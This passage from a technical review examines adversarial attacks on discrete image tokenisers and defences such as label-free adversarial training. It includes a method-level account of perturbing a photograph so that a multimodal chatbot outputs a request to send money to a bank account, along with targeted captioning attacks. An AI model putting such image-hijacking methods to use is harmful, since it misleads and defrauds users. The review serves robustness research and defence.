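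The attacker also needs very little information. The formula doesn't use labels, the codebook or the model that will read the tokens, so one perturbed image can disrupt a classifier, a search engine or a chatbot that shares the tokeniser. The attack also takes little compute because it runs only the tokeniser, and a language model that reads the tokens may have 10 to 100 times as many parameters.

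To solve the problem, the team used 100 steps of APGD, a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. The search can't start from the original image, because the distance there is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero. Starting from any small random perturbation of the image avoids this.

They also tried measuring the distance after rounding. With a straight-through estimator, the gradient is the same either way, but the loss value changes, and APGD uses that value to choose which perturbation to keep. At 4/255 on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, the larger version of FuseLIP kept 37.6% accuracy when the attack compared unrounded embeddings and 49.0% when it compared rounded ones. The attack on rounded embeddings is probably weaker because the distance between rounded vectors doesn't change when an embedding moves within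 a cell, so the loss doesn't show APGD when a perturbation has brought an embedding close to the boundary.

Moving the embeddings a long way doesn't guarantee a wrong answer, because a label-free attack has no information about which direction matters to the classifier. Under label-free attack at a radius of 2/255, the larger FuseLIP was still 70.5% accurate, but UniTok's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67.3% to 0.0%.

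### Attacking the whole system

A stronger attacker uses the labels and follows the gradient from the classification loss back through the entire model to the pixels. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did this with AutoAttack for classification and with 100 steps of APGD for retrieval, where the model must find the right image given a query that combines an image and text. In both cases, they used the straight-through estimator to pass the gradient back through the quantiser.

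For questions about images, they attacked UniTok-MLLM, which joins UniTok to a language model with 7 billion parameters. They combined one attack that pushed the model away from the correct answer with two that pushed it towards the answers "maybe" and "word".

The table shows the results for the original tokenisers, with no added defence.

| Model | Test | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
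| FuseLIP, small | Imagenette | 86.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| FuseLIP, small | Caltech101 | 69.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| FuseLIP, large | Imagenette | 93.6% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| FuseLIP, large | Caltech101 | 74.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| FuseLIP, large | OI-Crop (retrieval) | 71.8% | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| FuseLIP, large | OI-Pos (retrieval) | 69.2% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| UniTok | Imagenette | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UniTok | Caltech101 | 85.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
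| UniTok | ImageNet | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UniTok-MLLM | VQAv2 (questions) | 73.2% | 14.4% | 8.5% |
| UniTok-MLLM | OK-VQA (questions) | 59.6% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| UniTok-MLLM | GQA (questions) | 68.0% | 13.4% | 10.0% |

The FuseLIP scores on Imagenette and Caltech101 come from 500 images each, so 2.6% means 13 correct answers. Random guessing among Imagenette's ten classes would get about 50 right. The adversarially trained ImageNet models that Bunzel surveyed average 46.7% accuracy at 4/255, twice the radius at which UniTok's accuracy was already zero.

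The straight-through estimator worked well enough against the classifiers in the table, but it ignores where the other codebook entries lie. A better attack is therefore possible, and it could only lower these scores further. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026), which concerns speech recognition, describes an alternative that replaces the nearest entry with an average of all the entries, weighted towards the closer ones. Chen and colleagues attacked pixel rounding in much the same way in 2018.

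The question-answering scores don't fall to zero, possibly because the language model can guess some answers without the image. The label-free attack gives some support for this. At a radius of 16/255, it left UniTok-MLLM 30.6% accurate on VQAv2, although the same kind of attack had reduced UniTok's ImageNet accuracy to zero at 2/255.

FuseLIP and UniTok differ from Dr. ViT in many ways, but the team also tested a model closer to Dr. ViT's discrete-only version. They trained a vision transformer to classify Imagenette from the quantised features of a frozen TiTok tokeniser, without pixel tokens. Its accuracy was 75.8% on the original images and 0.0% under attack at 2/255. Dr. ViT uses a different tokeniser, VQGAN, but this is unlikely to protect it. VQGAN's tokens changed more often than TiTok's under random noise, and the standard Dr. ViT also lets perturbations in through its pixel tokens.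 However, nobody has published a test of Dr. ViT under this kind of attack.

### Choosing the wrong answer

An attacker can also aim for a particular result. One way, which needs no labels, is to pick a second image and search for a perturbation that brings the first image's embeddings close to the second's. With a perturbation of 4/255 and 2,000 steps, this attack made UniTok-MLLM caption a still life of fruit as a Samoyed dog at rest, and a train as a panda.

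An attacker with access to the whole language model can target any text. Bhagwatkar and colleagues perturbed a photograph of a pedestrian at a crossing so that UniTok-MLLM responded with a request to send money to a bank account. They show a few such examples but give no success rate, so we don't know how reliable these attacks are.

The team decoded the tokens back into pictures and found that the two kinds of attack affect the tokens differently. In their examples with UniTok at 8/255, the label-free attack made the decoded picture resemble the target image, and the classifier mislabelled that picture too. The attack on the whole classifier changed the label, but the decoded picture still looked like the original, and the classifier labelled that picture correctly. In such cases the tokens still represent the object, but the attacker has found a small change in their vectors that makes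 the classifier mislabel it.

### Almost every token changes, even when the attack fails

The team used 500 ImageNet images to count how many of TiTok's 128 tokens changed under the label-free attack, with separate counts for attacks that fooled FuseLIP and those that didn't.

| Average number of tokens changed | Small, 2/255 | Small, 4/255 | Large, 2/255 | Large, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 124.5 | 127.4 | 122.8 | 127.0 |
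| Attack failed | 76.8 | 125.4 | 118.3 | 126.0 |

TiTok kept about 2% of its tokens under failed attacks at 4/255. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, it kept 55% under random noise that was, by the earlier estimate, about as large overall. The difference gives a sense of how much the attacker's choice of direction matters.

This is much stronger evidence against the invariance argument than VQGAN's losses under random noise. The strict hypothesis, that no token changes, is false for TiTok, where all but two or three of the 128 tokens change. The weaker hypothesis, that enough tokens stay the same to preserve the answer, can't explain the failed attacks either, because two or three tokens are very unlikely to identify an object by themselves.

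More likely, FuseLIP gets these images right because the new tokens have vectors similar to the old ones. Guo and colleagues found that a decoder tolerates such replacements, and a classifier may too. If so, the smoothness of the model that processes the tokens protects the answer, and the rounding contributes little.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that changing the token indices is not enough for an attack to succeed, and that attackers should therefore target the embeddings. The counts at 4/255 support this, since successful and failed attacks differ by only one or two changed tokens. The small model at 2/255 is an exception. Failed attacks on it changed 77 tokens and successful ones changed 125, so images with more stable tokens were more likely to keep their label. Token stability may therefore still help as a defence, if a tokeniser can be made stable enough.

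### Why a narrow code didn't help

TiTok's code is very small. Each of its 128 tokens comes from a codebook of 8,192 entries, so an image of 256 by 256 pixels becomes at most

$$128\times\log_2 8{,}192=128\times 13=1{,}664\text{ bits},$$

compared with about 1.57 million bits of pixel values. That is less than the 1,960 bits in Dr. ViT's discrete tokens. UniTok keeps far more. It has eight codebooks of 4,096 entries, which makes 96 bits for each position, or 24,576 bits for an image with 256 positions.

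At 2/255, FuseLIP, which reads TiTok's tokens, scored 2.6% on Imagenette, and UniTok scored 0.0%. FuseLIP should have done much better than UniTok if discarding information protected a classifier from attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues leave the effect of code size to future work, and these models differ in too many ways to test it cleanly, but a code that discards 99.9% of the bits evidently doesn't provide useful protection by itself.

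An ordinary classifier shows why. Its final step picks the label with the highest score, which is also a form of rounding, and a severe one. A choice among ten labels carries only

$$\log_2 10\approx 3.3\text{ bits}.$$

Attackers can easily change this 3.3-bit output, because the network before the rounding step turns a small change in the pixels into a large change in the scores. A tokeniser has the same weakness. The number of bits limits how many codes exist, but not how easily a pixel change can turn one code into another.

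A narrow code may still help with sketches and paintings by keeping fine texture from the classifier. But an attacker only needs fine texture to influence which code the encoder chooses, even if the code itself doesn't carry that texture.

### A codebook on chest X-rays

Mansur and colleagues tested whether a codebook resists perturbations that were absent from its training data. They trained small classifiers on top of four frozen encoders to recognise 14 diseases in chest X-rays. One version used a plain head that adjusts the encoder's summary of the image, and the other rounds image features to a codebook of 128 entries. The team trained both on 78,468 unperturbed X-rays.

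Two of the five perturbations tested were attacks that need only the model's outputs. SPSA tries small random changes and uses the results to estimate a damaging direction. The Boundary Attack starts with a change large enough to flip the prediction and then shrinks it, here with 80 queries. The other three perturbations were random noise, a brightness change and a contrast change.

The scores are AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen image with a disease above a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The perturbed scores are averages over the five tests at their strongest settings.

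| Encoder | Plain head, clean | Perturbed | Loss | Codebook head, clean | Perturbed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXWorld | 0.58 | 0.54 | 6.9% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 10.0% |
| X-WIN | 0.63 | 0.61 | 3.2% | 0.59 | 0.51 | 13.6% |
| RadJEPA | 0.63 | 0.60 | 4.8% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 9.4% |
| I-JEPA | 0.65 | 0.58 | 10.8% | 0.70 | 0.55 | 21.4% |

With every encoder, the codebook head lost a larger share of its score. Mansur and colleagues conclude that a discrete bottleneck isn't enough without training on perturbed images. They suggest their codebook may have been too small and constrained to match the gains others have reported for vector quantisation.

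CheXWorld's codebook head lost more than its plain head, but it started much higher and still scored better under perturbation, at 0.63 against 0.54. Percentage losses in AUROC are also misleading, because random guessing scores 0.5, not zero. CheXWorld's plain head lost about half of its margin above 0.5, while its codebook head lost about a third. By this measure, the codebook head still did worse than the plain head for the other three encoders, and X-WIN's codebook head lost nearly all of its margin.

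The design also makes this a poor test of discrete tokens as a defence. The codebook sits behind a continuous encoder and rounds its features, so the perturbation has already passed through a deep network before any rounding takes place. (The same is true of most tokenisers, but here nobody trained the encoder to work with a codebook.) The head then adds the unrounded features back to the rounded ones:

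$$F=H+Q,$$

where $H$ holds the features before rounding and $Q$ the codebook vectors. Even if every code stayed the same, a change in $H$ would reach the classifier directly, much as the pixel tokens bypass the quantiser in Dr. ViT.

The comparison isn't well matched either. The plain head was tested on 1,000 images and the codebook head on 3,000. The codebook head also gets a grid of patch features, while the plain head gets one vector for the whole image, which may be why their clean scores differ so much.

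The attacks also seem to have been weak. SPSA had no measurable effect on the plain head with three of the four encoders, even at its strongest setting of 0.20, which would be a radius of 51/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Some codebook results are also oddly uniform. RadJEPA's codebook head scored between 0.57 and 0.59 under all five perturbations, while its plain head ranged from 0.53 to 0.64. Part of the codebook head's drop may have come from something other than the perturbations that all five tests shared. The study is a reason to doubt that adding a codebook makes a model robust, but it is much weaker evidence than the attacks on TiTok and UniTok.

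### Is rounding better than not rounding?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the rounding step. That would take equally strong attacks on two classifiers, one using an encoder's rounded outputs and the other its unrounded outputs. No published study appears to have done this for images. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested no continuous version of their tokenisers. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic compared discrete and continuous codes, but on radio signals and only under standard gradient attacks.

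*Discrete Latent Features Ablate Adversarial Attack* (Chen et al., 2026) makes the most direct case for rounding. The method rebuilds a vision-language model's internal features from discrete ones, and the paper reports that this substantially reduces the difference between the features of clean and attacked images. But the full method also uses adversarial training and fuses two sets of class scores, so its overall robustness can't be credited to the codebook.

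Xiaofeng Mao and colleagues at least kept the classifier the same in their test. For each of two classifiers trained with their method, they compared accuracy on ordinary test images with accuracy on the same images after VQGAN had converted them to tokens and back.

| Classifier and input | Clean | Under FGSM | On DamageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original image | 76.52% | 30.66% | 14.42% |
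| ResNet-50, rebuilt image | 74.8% | 55.4% | 20.44% |
| ViT-Base, original image | 81.46% | 51.82% | 45.70% |
| ViT-Base, rebuilt image | 80.12% | 61.65% | 50.4% |

Rebuilding the image raised accuracy under FGSM by 25 points for the ResNet-50 and 10 points for the transformer, but by only 6 and 5 points on DamageNet. The team doesn't explain how it computed the FGSM gradient with VQGAN in front of the classifier, so a poor gradient may account for much of the FGSM gains. It can't account for the DamageNet gains, because those images were fixed in advance. Those gains suggest that VQGAN removes part of a perturbation that wasn't designed to survive it, but an attacker who knows about the tokeniser wouldn't use such a perturbation.

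The matched experiment is missing, but existing results limit what it could find. At 2/255, FuseLIP's robust accuracy on Imagenette is 2.6%, and UniTok's is zero on all three of its classification tests. An unrounded version of either model couldn't score below zero, so rounding adds at most 2.6 points for FuseLIP and nothing for UniTok on these tests. If rounding offers these models any real protection as classifiers, it must be against perturbations smaller than 2/255.

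## How can a discrete tokeniser or its classifier be trained to resist perturbations?

Training a tokeniser on attacked images restores much of the accuracy lost to attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues retrained only the tokeniser's encoder, without labels. This raised the larger FuseLIP's average accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 0.6% to 38.3%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 77.3% to 72.2%. A continuous image encoder trained in nearly the same way does better on ImageNet, so the gain probably comes from the adversarial training rather than the codebook.

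### Retraining the encoder without labels

The defence reuses the team's label-free attack. Let $h_i^{\theta}$ be the $i$-th output of the encoder in training, and $h_i^{\text{orig}}$ the same output from a frozen copy of the original encoder. For a set $D$ of training images, the goal is

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert h_i^{\theta}(x+\delta)-h_i^{\text{orig}}(x)\rVert_2^2.$$

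For each image, training uses ten steps of APGD to search for the perturbation that pushes the embeddings furthest from the originals. It then updates the encoder's weights to bring the embeddings back towards the originals. Training made one pass through ImageNet at each of four perturbation radii, from 4/255 to 16/255.

The frozen copy gives the encoder a fixed target. If the loss only compared the encoder's outputs for an attacked image and its clean version, the encoder could minimise it by returning the same vector for every image.

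The codebook and all later components stay unchanged. FuseLIP's transformer and UniTok-MLLM's language model were trained on the original codebook vectors, so changing those vectors would require retraining both. An encoder that reproduces the original embeddings can replace the old encoder without this retraining.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues point out that quantisation could make this easier, because the match doesn't have to be exact. Let $d_i$ be the distance from a target to the edge of its quantisation cell. If the embedding ends up within $d_i$ of the target, rounding removes the error completely. Every token is guaranteed to stay the same if the true maximum of the inner sum is below the smallest $d_i^2$. But a ten-step search may miss that maximum, so a low training loss is not a guarantee. The loss also doesn't depend on where the edges are. An error of 0.2 adds the same amount to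 the loss whether the edge is 0.1 away, where the token may change, or a full unit away, where it can't.

Some tokenisers are called robust because they tolerate a different kind of error. RobusTok, for example, is trained so that its decoder still produces a good picture when an image generator predicts wrong tokens. Those errors arise after encoding, so learning to tolerate them doesn't prevent a perturbed photograph from getting different tokens.

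### Accuracy at each training radius

The team tested the new encoders with the same end-to-end attacks that had broken the original models, including AutoAttack for classification. In the table, FuseLIP's scores are averaged over two classification and two retrieval tests, and UniTok-MLLM's over three sets of questions about images.

| Training radius | FuseLIP, clean | FuseLIP, 4/255 | UniTok on ImageNet, clean | UniTok on ImageNet, 4/255 | UniTok-MLLM, clean | UniTok-MLLM, 4/255 |
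|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.3% | 0.6% | 67.3% | 0.0% | 66.9% | 6.4% |
| 4/255 | 74.6% | 27.0% | 66.9% | 10.5% | 62.5% | 35.2% |
| 8/255 | 72.2% | 38.3% | 58.3% | 23.6% | 59.1% | 39.4% |
| 12/255 | 68.1% | 40.0% | 50.4% | 25.6% | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | 63.5% | 40.6% | 42.3% | 23.6% | 54.6% | 38.6% |

A training radius of 8/255 gives most of the benefit. For FuseLIP, raising the radius from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 2.4 points and raises accuracy under attack by 11.3. Raising it again to 16/255 lowers clean accuracy by another 8.7 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 2.3. Training at 8/255 protects better against perturbations of 4/255 than training at 4/255 does. One likely reason is that the training attack is much weaker than AutoAttack, and a larger radius compensates for this.

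The protection extends to tasks not used in training. With an encoder trained at 8/255, FuseLIP's retrieval accuracy under attack at 4/255 rises from 0.8% to 35.8% on OI-Crop and from 1.4% to 35.6% on OI-Pos. The smaller FuseLIP gains almost as much. Its average accuracy under attack rises from 0.4% to 33.2%, while its clean accuracy falls from 70.2% to 67.3%.

Accuracy under attack depends heavily on the dataset. The same UniTok encoder that keeps 23.6% accuracy on ImageNet keeps 82.7% on the much easier Imagenette. The adversarially trained ImageNet models in Bunzel's survey average 46.7% at 4/255, and UniTok's best ImageNet result is only a little over half that. Those models learned from ImageNet's labels, however, whereas UniTok classifies "zero-shot", by finding the class name whose text embedding best matches the image.

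The retrained encoder also resisted attempts to make UniTok-MLLM produce a chosen caption. The model still described the still life as fruit when the image was perturbed to produce a caption about a Samoyed, and the perturbation meant to produce a request for money also failed. The evidence is a few examples with no success rate, as it was for the attacks on the original model.

### Training the whole system instead

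Ordinary adversarial training uses labels and updates the whole model. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a classifier on TiTok and trained the encoder, codebook and classifier together this way on Imagenette at 4/255. It was 90.6% accurate on clean images and 79.4% accurate under attack at 2/255. The larger FuseLIP, whose encoder was adversarially trained without labels at 8/255, scores 89.6% and 69.0%, but it is a zero-shot model that was not trained specifically on Imagenette's ten classes.

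The end-to-end tokeniser was much less useful outside the classifier it was trained with. In FuseLIP, it reduced clean accuracy from 69.2% to 31.8% on OI-Pos and from 71.8% to 15.2% on OI-Crop. The encoder and codebook had adapted to one classifier and ten classes, while FuseLIP's transformer was still fitted to the old vectors. With the label-free encoder, clean accuracy was 64.8% on OI-Pos and 62.0% on OI-Crop.

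Label-free training is also faster than end-to-end training. With the small model, a training step took 1.17 seconds per sample instead of 2.56, because it updates only the encoder's 25.8 million parameters rather than all 68 million. The time saved should be far greater for UniTok-MLLM, whose language model has 7 billion parameters.

Since the method needs no labels, it can use almost any collection of images. It worked on CC3M, a set of web images about three times the size of ImageNet that the tokeniser had never seen, but the extra images brought no gain. For the larger model, training on CC3M at 8/255 gives an average of 37.8% at 4/255, slightly below the 38.3% from ImageNet, and clean accuracy is 1.9 points lower. A summary table in the paper seems to show that CC3M works better, but it puts the small model's scores in the ImageNet row and the larger model's in the CC3M row.

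### Did the tokens really stop changing?

The label-free attack usually changes about 125 of the original TiTok's 128 tokens. When the team repeated this count on the retrained versions, it reported an average of 0.0 at both 2/255 and 4/255, except for the larger tokeniser trained at 4/255. For that one, attacks at 4/255 changed 18.1 tokens when they failed and 105.0 when they succeeded.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that the retrained tokenisers are stable against this attack. Taken at face value, the zeros would be the first real support for the strict hypothesis that no permitted perturbation changes any token. But the table also gives 0.0 for successful attacks, which is impossible. FuseLIP receives an image only as tokens, so an attack can't change its answer without changing at least one token, and the average number of changed tokens over successful attacks can't be below 1.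 Perhaps no attack succeeded and the zero stands for an empty group, or perhaps the count of successes includes images that the model already got wrong.

Tokens still change under a stronger attack. AutoAttack at 4/255 cuts the larger FuseLIP's accuracy on Imagenette from 83.4% to 50.0%, even with the encoder trained at 16/255. At least one token must have changed in at least a third of the images. For UniTok trained at 8/255, accuracy on ImageNet falls from 58.3% to 23.6%, so tokens changed in about 60% of the images it had classified correctly.

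The zeros therefore probably reflect a weak attack more than stable tokens. These encoders were trained against the same attack, which now has almost no effect at small radii. UniTok trained at 12/255 scores 53.0% under the label-free attack at both 2/255 and 4/255. That is above its clean accuracy of 50.4%, so the clean and attacked tests can't have used identical images and settings. Athalye and colleagues list it as a warning sign when a larger radius doesn't help the attacker. The attack does cut accuracy at 16/255, to 11.1%.

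A count of the tokens that change under AutoAttack would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report one. Without it, we can't tell whether the remaining robustness comes from tokens that stay the same, as the invariance argument predicts, or from tokens that are replaced by others with similar vectors.

### A continuous encoder trained the same way

The method comes from earlier work on CLIP, a widely used model with continuous embeddings that matches images with text. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, trained CLIP's image encoder $\phi$ to minimise

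$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\rVert_2^2.$$

This is the tokeniser loss with one embedding per image instead of $T$. Both teams trained on ImageNet without labels, using ten attack steps per image, and both CLIP and UniTok use a large vision transformer as the encoder. Their results are so far the closest available comparison between a continuous encoder (CLIP) and a discrete one (UniTok). The table shows both after training at 4/255. For VQAv2, a set of questions about images, the CLIP encoder is part of LLaVA-1.5, a multimodal model with a 7-billion-parameter language model.

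| Test | Encoder | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | CLIP, continuous | 70.4% | 52.4% | 33.3% |
| ImageNet | UniTok, discrete | 66.9% | 31.9% | 10.5% |
| Caltech101 | CLIP, continuous | 84.7% | 76.7% | 64.1% |
| Caltech101 | UniTok, discrete | 81.2% | 56.9% | 22.4% |
| VQAv2 | CLIP, continuous | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |
| VQAv2 | UniTok, discrete | 67.4% | 50.5% | 44.4% |

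The continuous CLIP encoder is far ahead on ImageNet classification, where no version of UniTok matches it at any training radius, on clean or attacked images. Part of the gap may come from training, since CLIP had two passes through ImageNet and UniTok had one. CLIP also started from a higher clean accuracy, 74.9% against 67.3%. Schlarmann and colleagues used only the first two of AutoAttack's four attacks, so the robustness scores might be a little lower with all four. On the other hand, the attack on UniTok had to approximate the gradient of the rounding step, which should have made UniTok look more robust.

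The order is reversed on VQAv2, where UniTok-MLLM leads by 14 points at 4/255. Part of that lead existed before training, since the original UniTok-MLLM answered 8.5% of the questions correctly under attack at that radius and the original LLaVA answered none. Training added 35.9 points for UniTok-MLLM and 30.5 for LLaVA. At 2/255, LLaVA gained slightly more, 37.8 points against 36.1. Schlarmann and colleagues also tested LLaVA with a series of attacks against several correct answers for each question, then repeated the search at higher numerical precision, whereas UniTok-MLLM faced one such attack and two aimed at fixed words. The two language models may also differ in how many questions they can answer without the picture.

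The continuous model has also withstood a harder test, in which the attacker chooses the output. Schlarmann and colleagues ran 10,000 attack steps at 4/255 to make LLaVA produce one of six messages, using 25 images for each. All 150 attempts succeeded with the original encoder, and none did with the encoder trained at 4/255. The number of steps matters, because attacks on even the original model succeeded much less often after 500 steps. The examples for UniTok-MLLM used 2,000.

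In theory, a codebook could help or hurt, because it erases some small errors and magnifies others. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that with a continuous encoder, an image's match with any text changes at most in proportion to the error remaining in its embedding. A small error then has a limited effect but is never quite removed. The classification results don't suggest that the codebook's benefit outweighs its risk, but the models differ in too many ways to settle the question.

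### Using the tokeniser only during training

Discrete adversarial training, which Xiaofeng Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022, hardens the classifier and leaves the tokeniser alone. If $Q(x)$ is the image that VQGAN rebuilds from the tokens of $x$, the classifier learns from the perturbed images that solve

$$\max_{\delta}\;L(Q(x+\delta),\,y,\,\theta).$$

Each training step has four parts:

1. VQGAN turns the training image $x$ into tokens and back into a picture, $\hat{x}=Q(x)$.
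2. The classifier processes $\hat{x}$, and the gradient of its loss gives a perturbation, $\delta=\alpha\nabla_{\hat{x}}L(\hat{x},y,\theta)$, where $\alpha$ is normally 0.1.
3. VQGAN rebuilds the perturbed image $x+\delta$. Some tokens are now different, so the result differs from $\hat{x}$ in content and not just in faint noise.
4. The classifier trains on this second rebuilt image with the original label.

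Computing the exact gradient would require backpropagating through VQGAN's decoder and encoder, which would more than triple the memory and computing needed. The method instead applies a straight-through estimator to the whole of VQGAN, treating it as the identity. Training then takes 3.5 times as much computing as normal, compared with 11 times for adversarial training with ten attack steps. The method does not limit the size of $\delta$, and limiting it to 1/255 made the results worse.

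The finished classifier normally reads ordinary pixels, without VQGAN. There is no rounding step that could remove an attacker's changes, so any protection has to come from what the classifier learned. Experiments with ResNet-50 help show where the benefit comes from.

| Training images | Clean | Under FGSM | On DamageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.13% | 12.19% | 5.94% |
| Rebuilt by VQGAN, no perturbation | 76.38% | 23.94% | 9.12% |
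| Rebuilt, 3.8% of tokens replaced at random | 76.47% | 29.01% | 10.70% |
| Rebuilt, 3.8% of tokens changed by the attack | 76.52% | 30.66% | 14.42% |
| Rebuilt, 13% of tokens changed by the attack | 74.28% | 36.20% | 17.76% |

Almost two-thirds of the standard method's gain under FGSM, the one-step attack, comes from training on rebuilt images, before any perturbation is added. Random token changes provide most of the rest. The choice of perturbation matters more on DamageNet, a set of ready-made adversarial images, where it accounts for 3.7 of the 8.5 points gained. Reducing the codebook from 16,384 entries to 256 left clean accuracy unchanged and lowered accuracy under FGSM by only 0.2 points.

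The method helps most on shifted test sets. For a ViT-Base, it lowers the mean corruption error from 54.50 to 44.65 and raises accuracy on ImageNet-A from 19.03% to 30.15%. It also raises clean accuracy by 1.6 points, whereas standard adversarial training usually lowers it. Xiaofeng Mao and colleagues suggest that their training images do less harm than ordinary adversarial examples because they look more like real photographs. They measured the statistics of a network's internal signals and found that these images were closer to clean images than ordinary adversarial examples were.

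There is less evidence on attacks. Besides FGSM and DamageNet, the team tested AutoAttack at radii of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, but not at 2/255 or 4/255. It also tested two attacks that don't limit the change to each pixel value: AdvDrop, which removes detail from the image, and PerC-Adversarial, which makes colour changes that people barely notice. Accuracy improved under AutoAttack and both of these attacks. The team also compared its ResNet-50 with one trained by standard adversarial training at 4/255, which had only 63.86% clean accuracy and a much higher corruption error (85.14 against 74.16). The comparison leaves out accuracy under attack, which standard adversarial training is meant to improve.

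### A codebook inside the classifier

A codebook can also round a classifier's internal features. *Vector Quantization with Self-Attention for Quality-Independent Representation Learning* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, CVPR 2023) places a codebook with 10,000 entries near the end of a ResNet-50. The network joins the rounded features to the unrounded ones, and a self-attention module processes the result before the final layers classify the image. The network trains on clean and corrupted images together, using the usual classification loss plus the codebook and commitment losses of the VQ-VAE.

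The aim is for a corrupted image and its clean original to use the same codebook entries, but the loss doesn't require this because it never compares the two.

| Design | Clean accuracy | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| No codebook | 73.1% | 53.7 |
| Rounded features only | 74.3% | 50.1 |
| Rounded and original features added | 74.7% | 48.9 |
| Rounded and original features side by side | 76.2% | 45.7 |
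| Side by side, with self-attention | 76.6% | 43.1 |

Rounding alone lowers the error by 3.6 points, and also keeping the unrounded features lowers it by another 4.4. Restoring pixel tokens similarly helped Dr. ViT, which is again hard to explain by invariance. The full design also has 58 million parameters instead of 25 million, and Yang and colleagues don't test adding a continuous component of the same size, so extra capacity may explain some of the improvement.

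The corruption scores are also easier to achieve than they look, because the network was trained on the same 15 kinds of corruption that the score measures. Training on them without a codebook lowers the error from 76.7 to 53.7, more than twice the further reduction from adding the codebook and attention module. On four kinds of corruption missing from the training data, the network averages 60.2% accuracy, compared with 46.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 58.1% for QualNet, an earlier method trained on the same corruptions. Its lead over the ordinary network is 33 points for speckle noise, which resembles the noise in the training data, but less than 3 points for changes in colour saturation.

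In a separate experiment without corrupted training images, the design lowered the corruption error from 76.7 to 71.1 and raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36.2% to 38.6%. These gains are smaller, but they are fairer evidence of general robustness. The main experiments include no optimised attack.

### A codebook in front of the classifier

*Defense Frameworks Against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (He, 2024) describes VQUNet, which He developed with Mukesh Singhal to clean an image before it reaches an existing classifier. VQUNet builds on the U-Net, a network that compresses an image in stages and then rebuilds it. Shortcuts carry fine detail from the early stages to the later ones, which makes the rebuilt image sharper but would also let a perturbation through. VQUNet therefore rounds the features on the shortcuts as well, using a separate codebook at each depth. Unlike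 Dr. ViT and the network by Yang and colleagues, it has no continuous path around the codebooks, so the rebuilt image would be exactly the same if a perturbation changed none of the codes.

He tests VQUNet on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, against four standard attacks, including FGSM and projected gradient descent. He reports that it beats earlier image-cleaning defences by a considerable margin under several attacks, especially strong ones, and that cleaning unperturbed images lowers the classifier's accuracy by less than 1%.

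The strength of those results depends on whether the attacker could see the filter. In the dissertation's preceding chapter, on a similar filter without codebooks, He describes a white-box attacker as one who knows the classifier's architecture and parameters. If the VQUNet tests follow that definition, they measure how well the filter removes perturbations that weren't designed to survive it, as in the early tests of pixel rounding. He tested another of the dissertation's filters against an attacker with access to the entire defence, but the VQUNet chapter has no section on such a test. The natural next step would be to attack VQUNet through its codebooks with a straight-through estimator.
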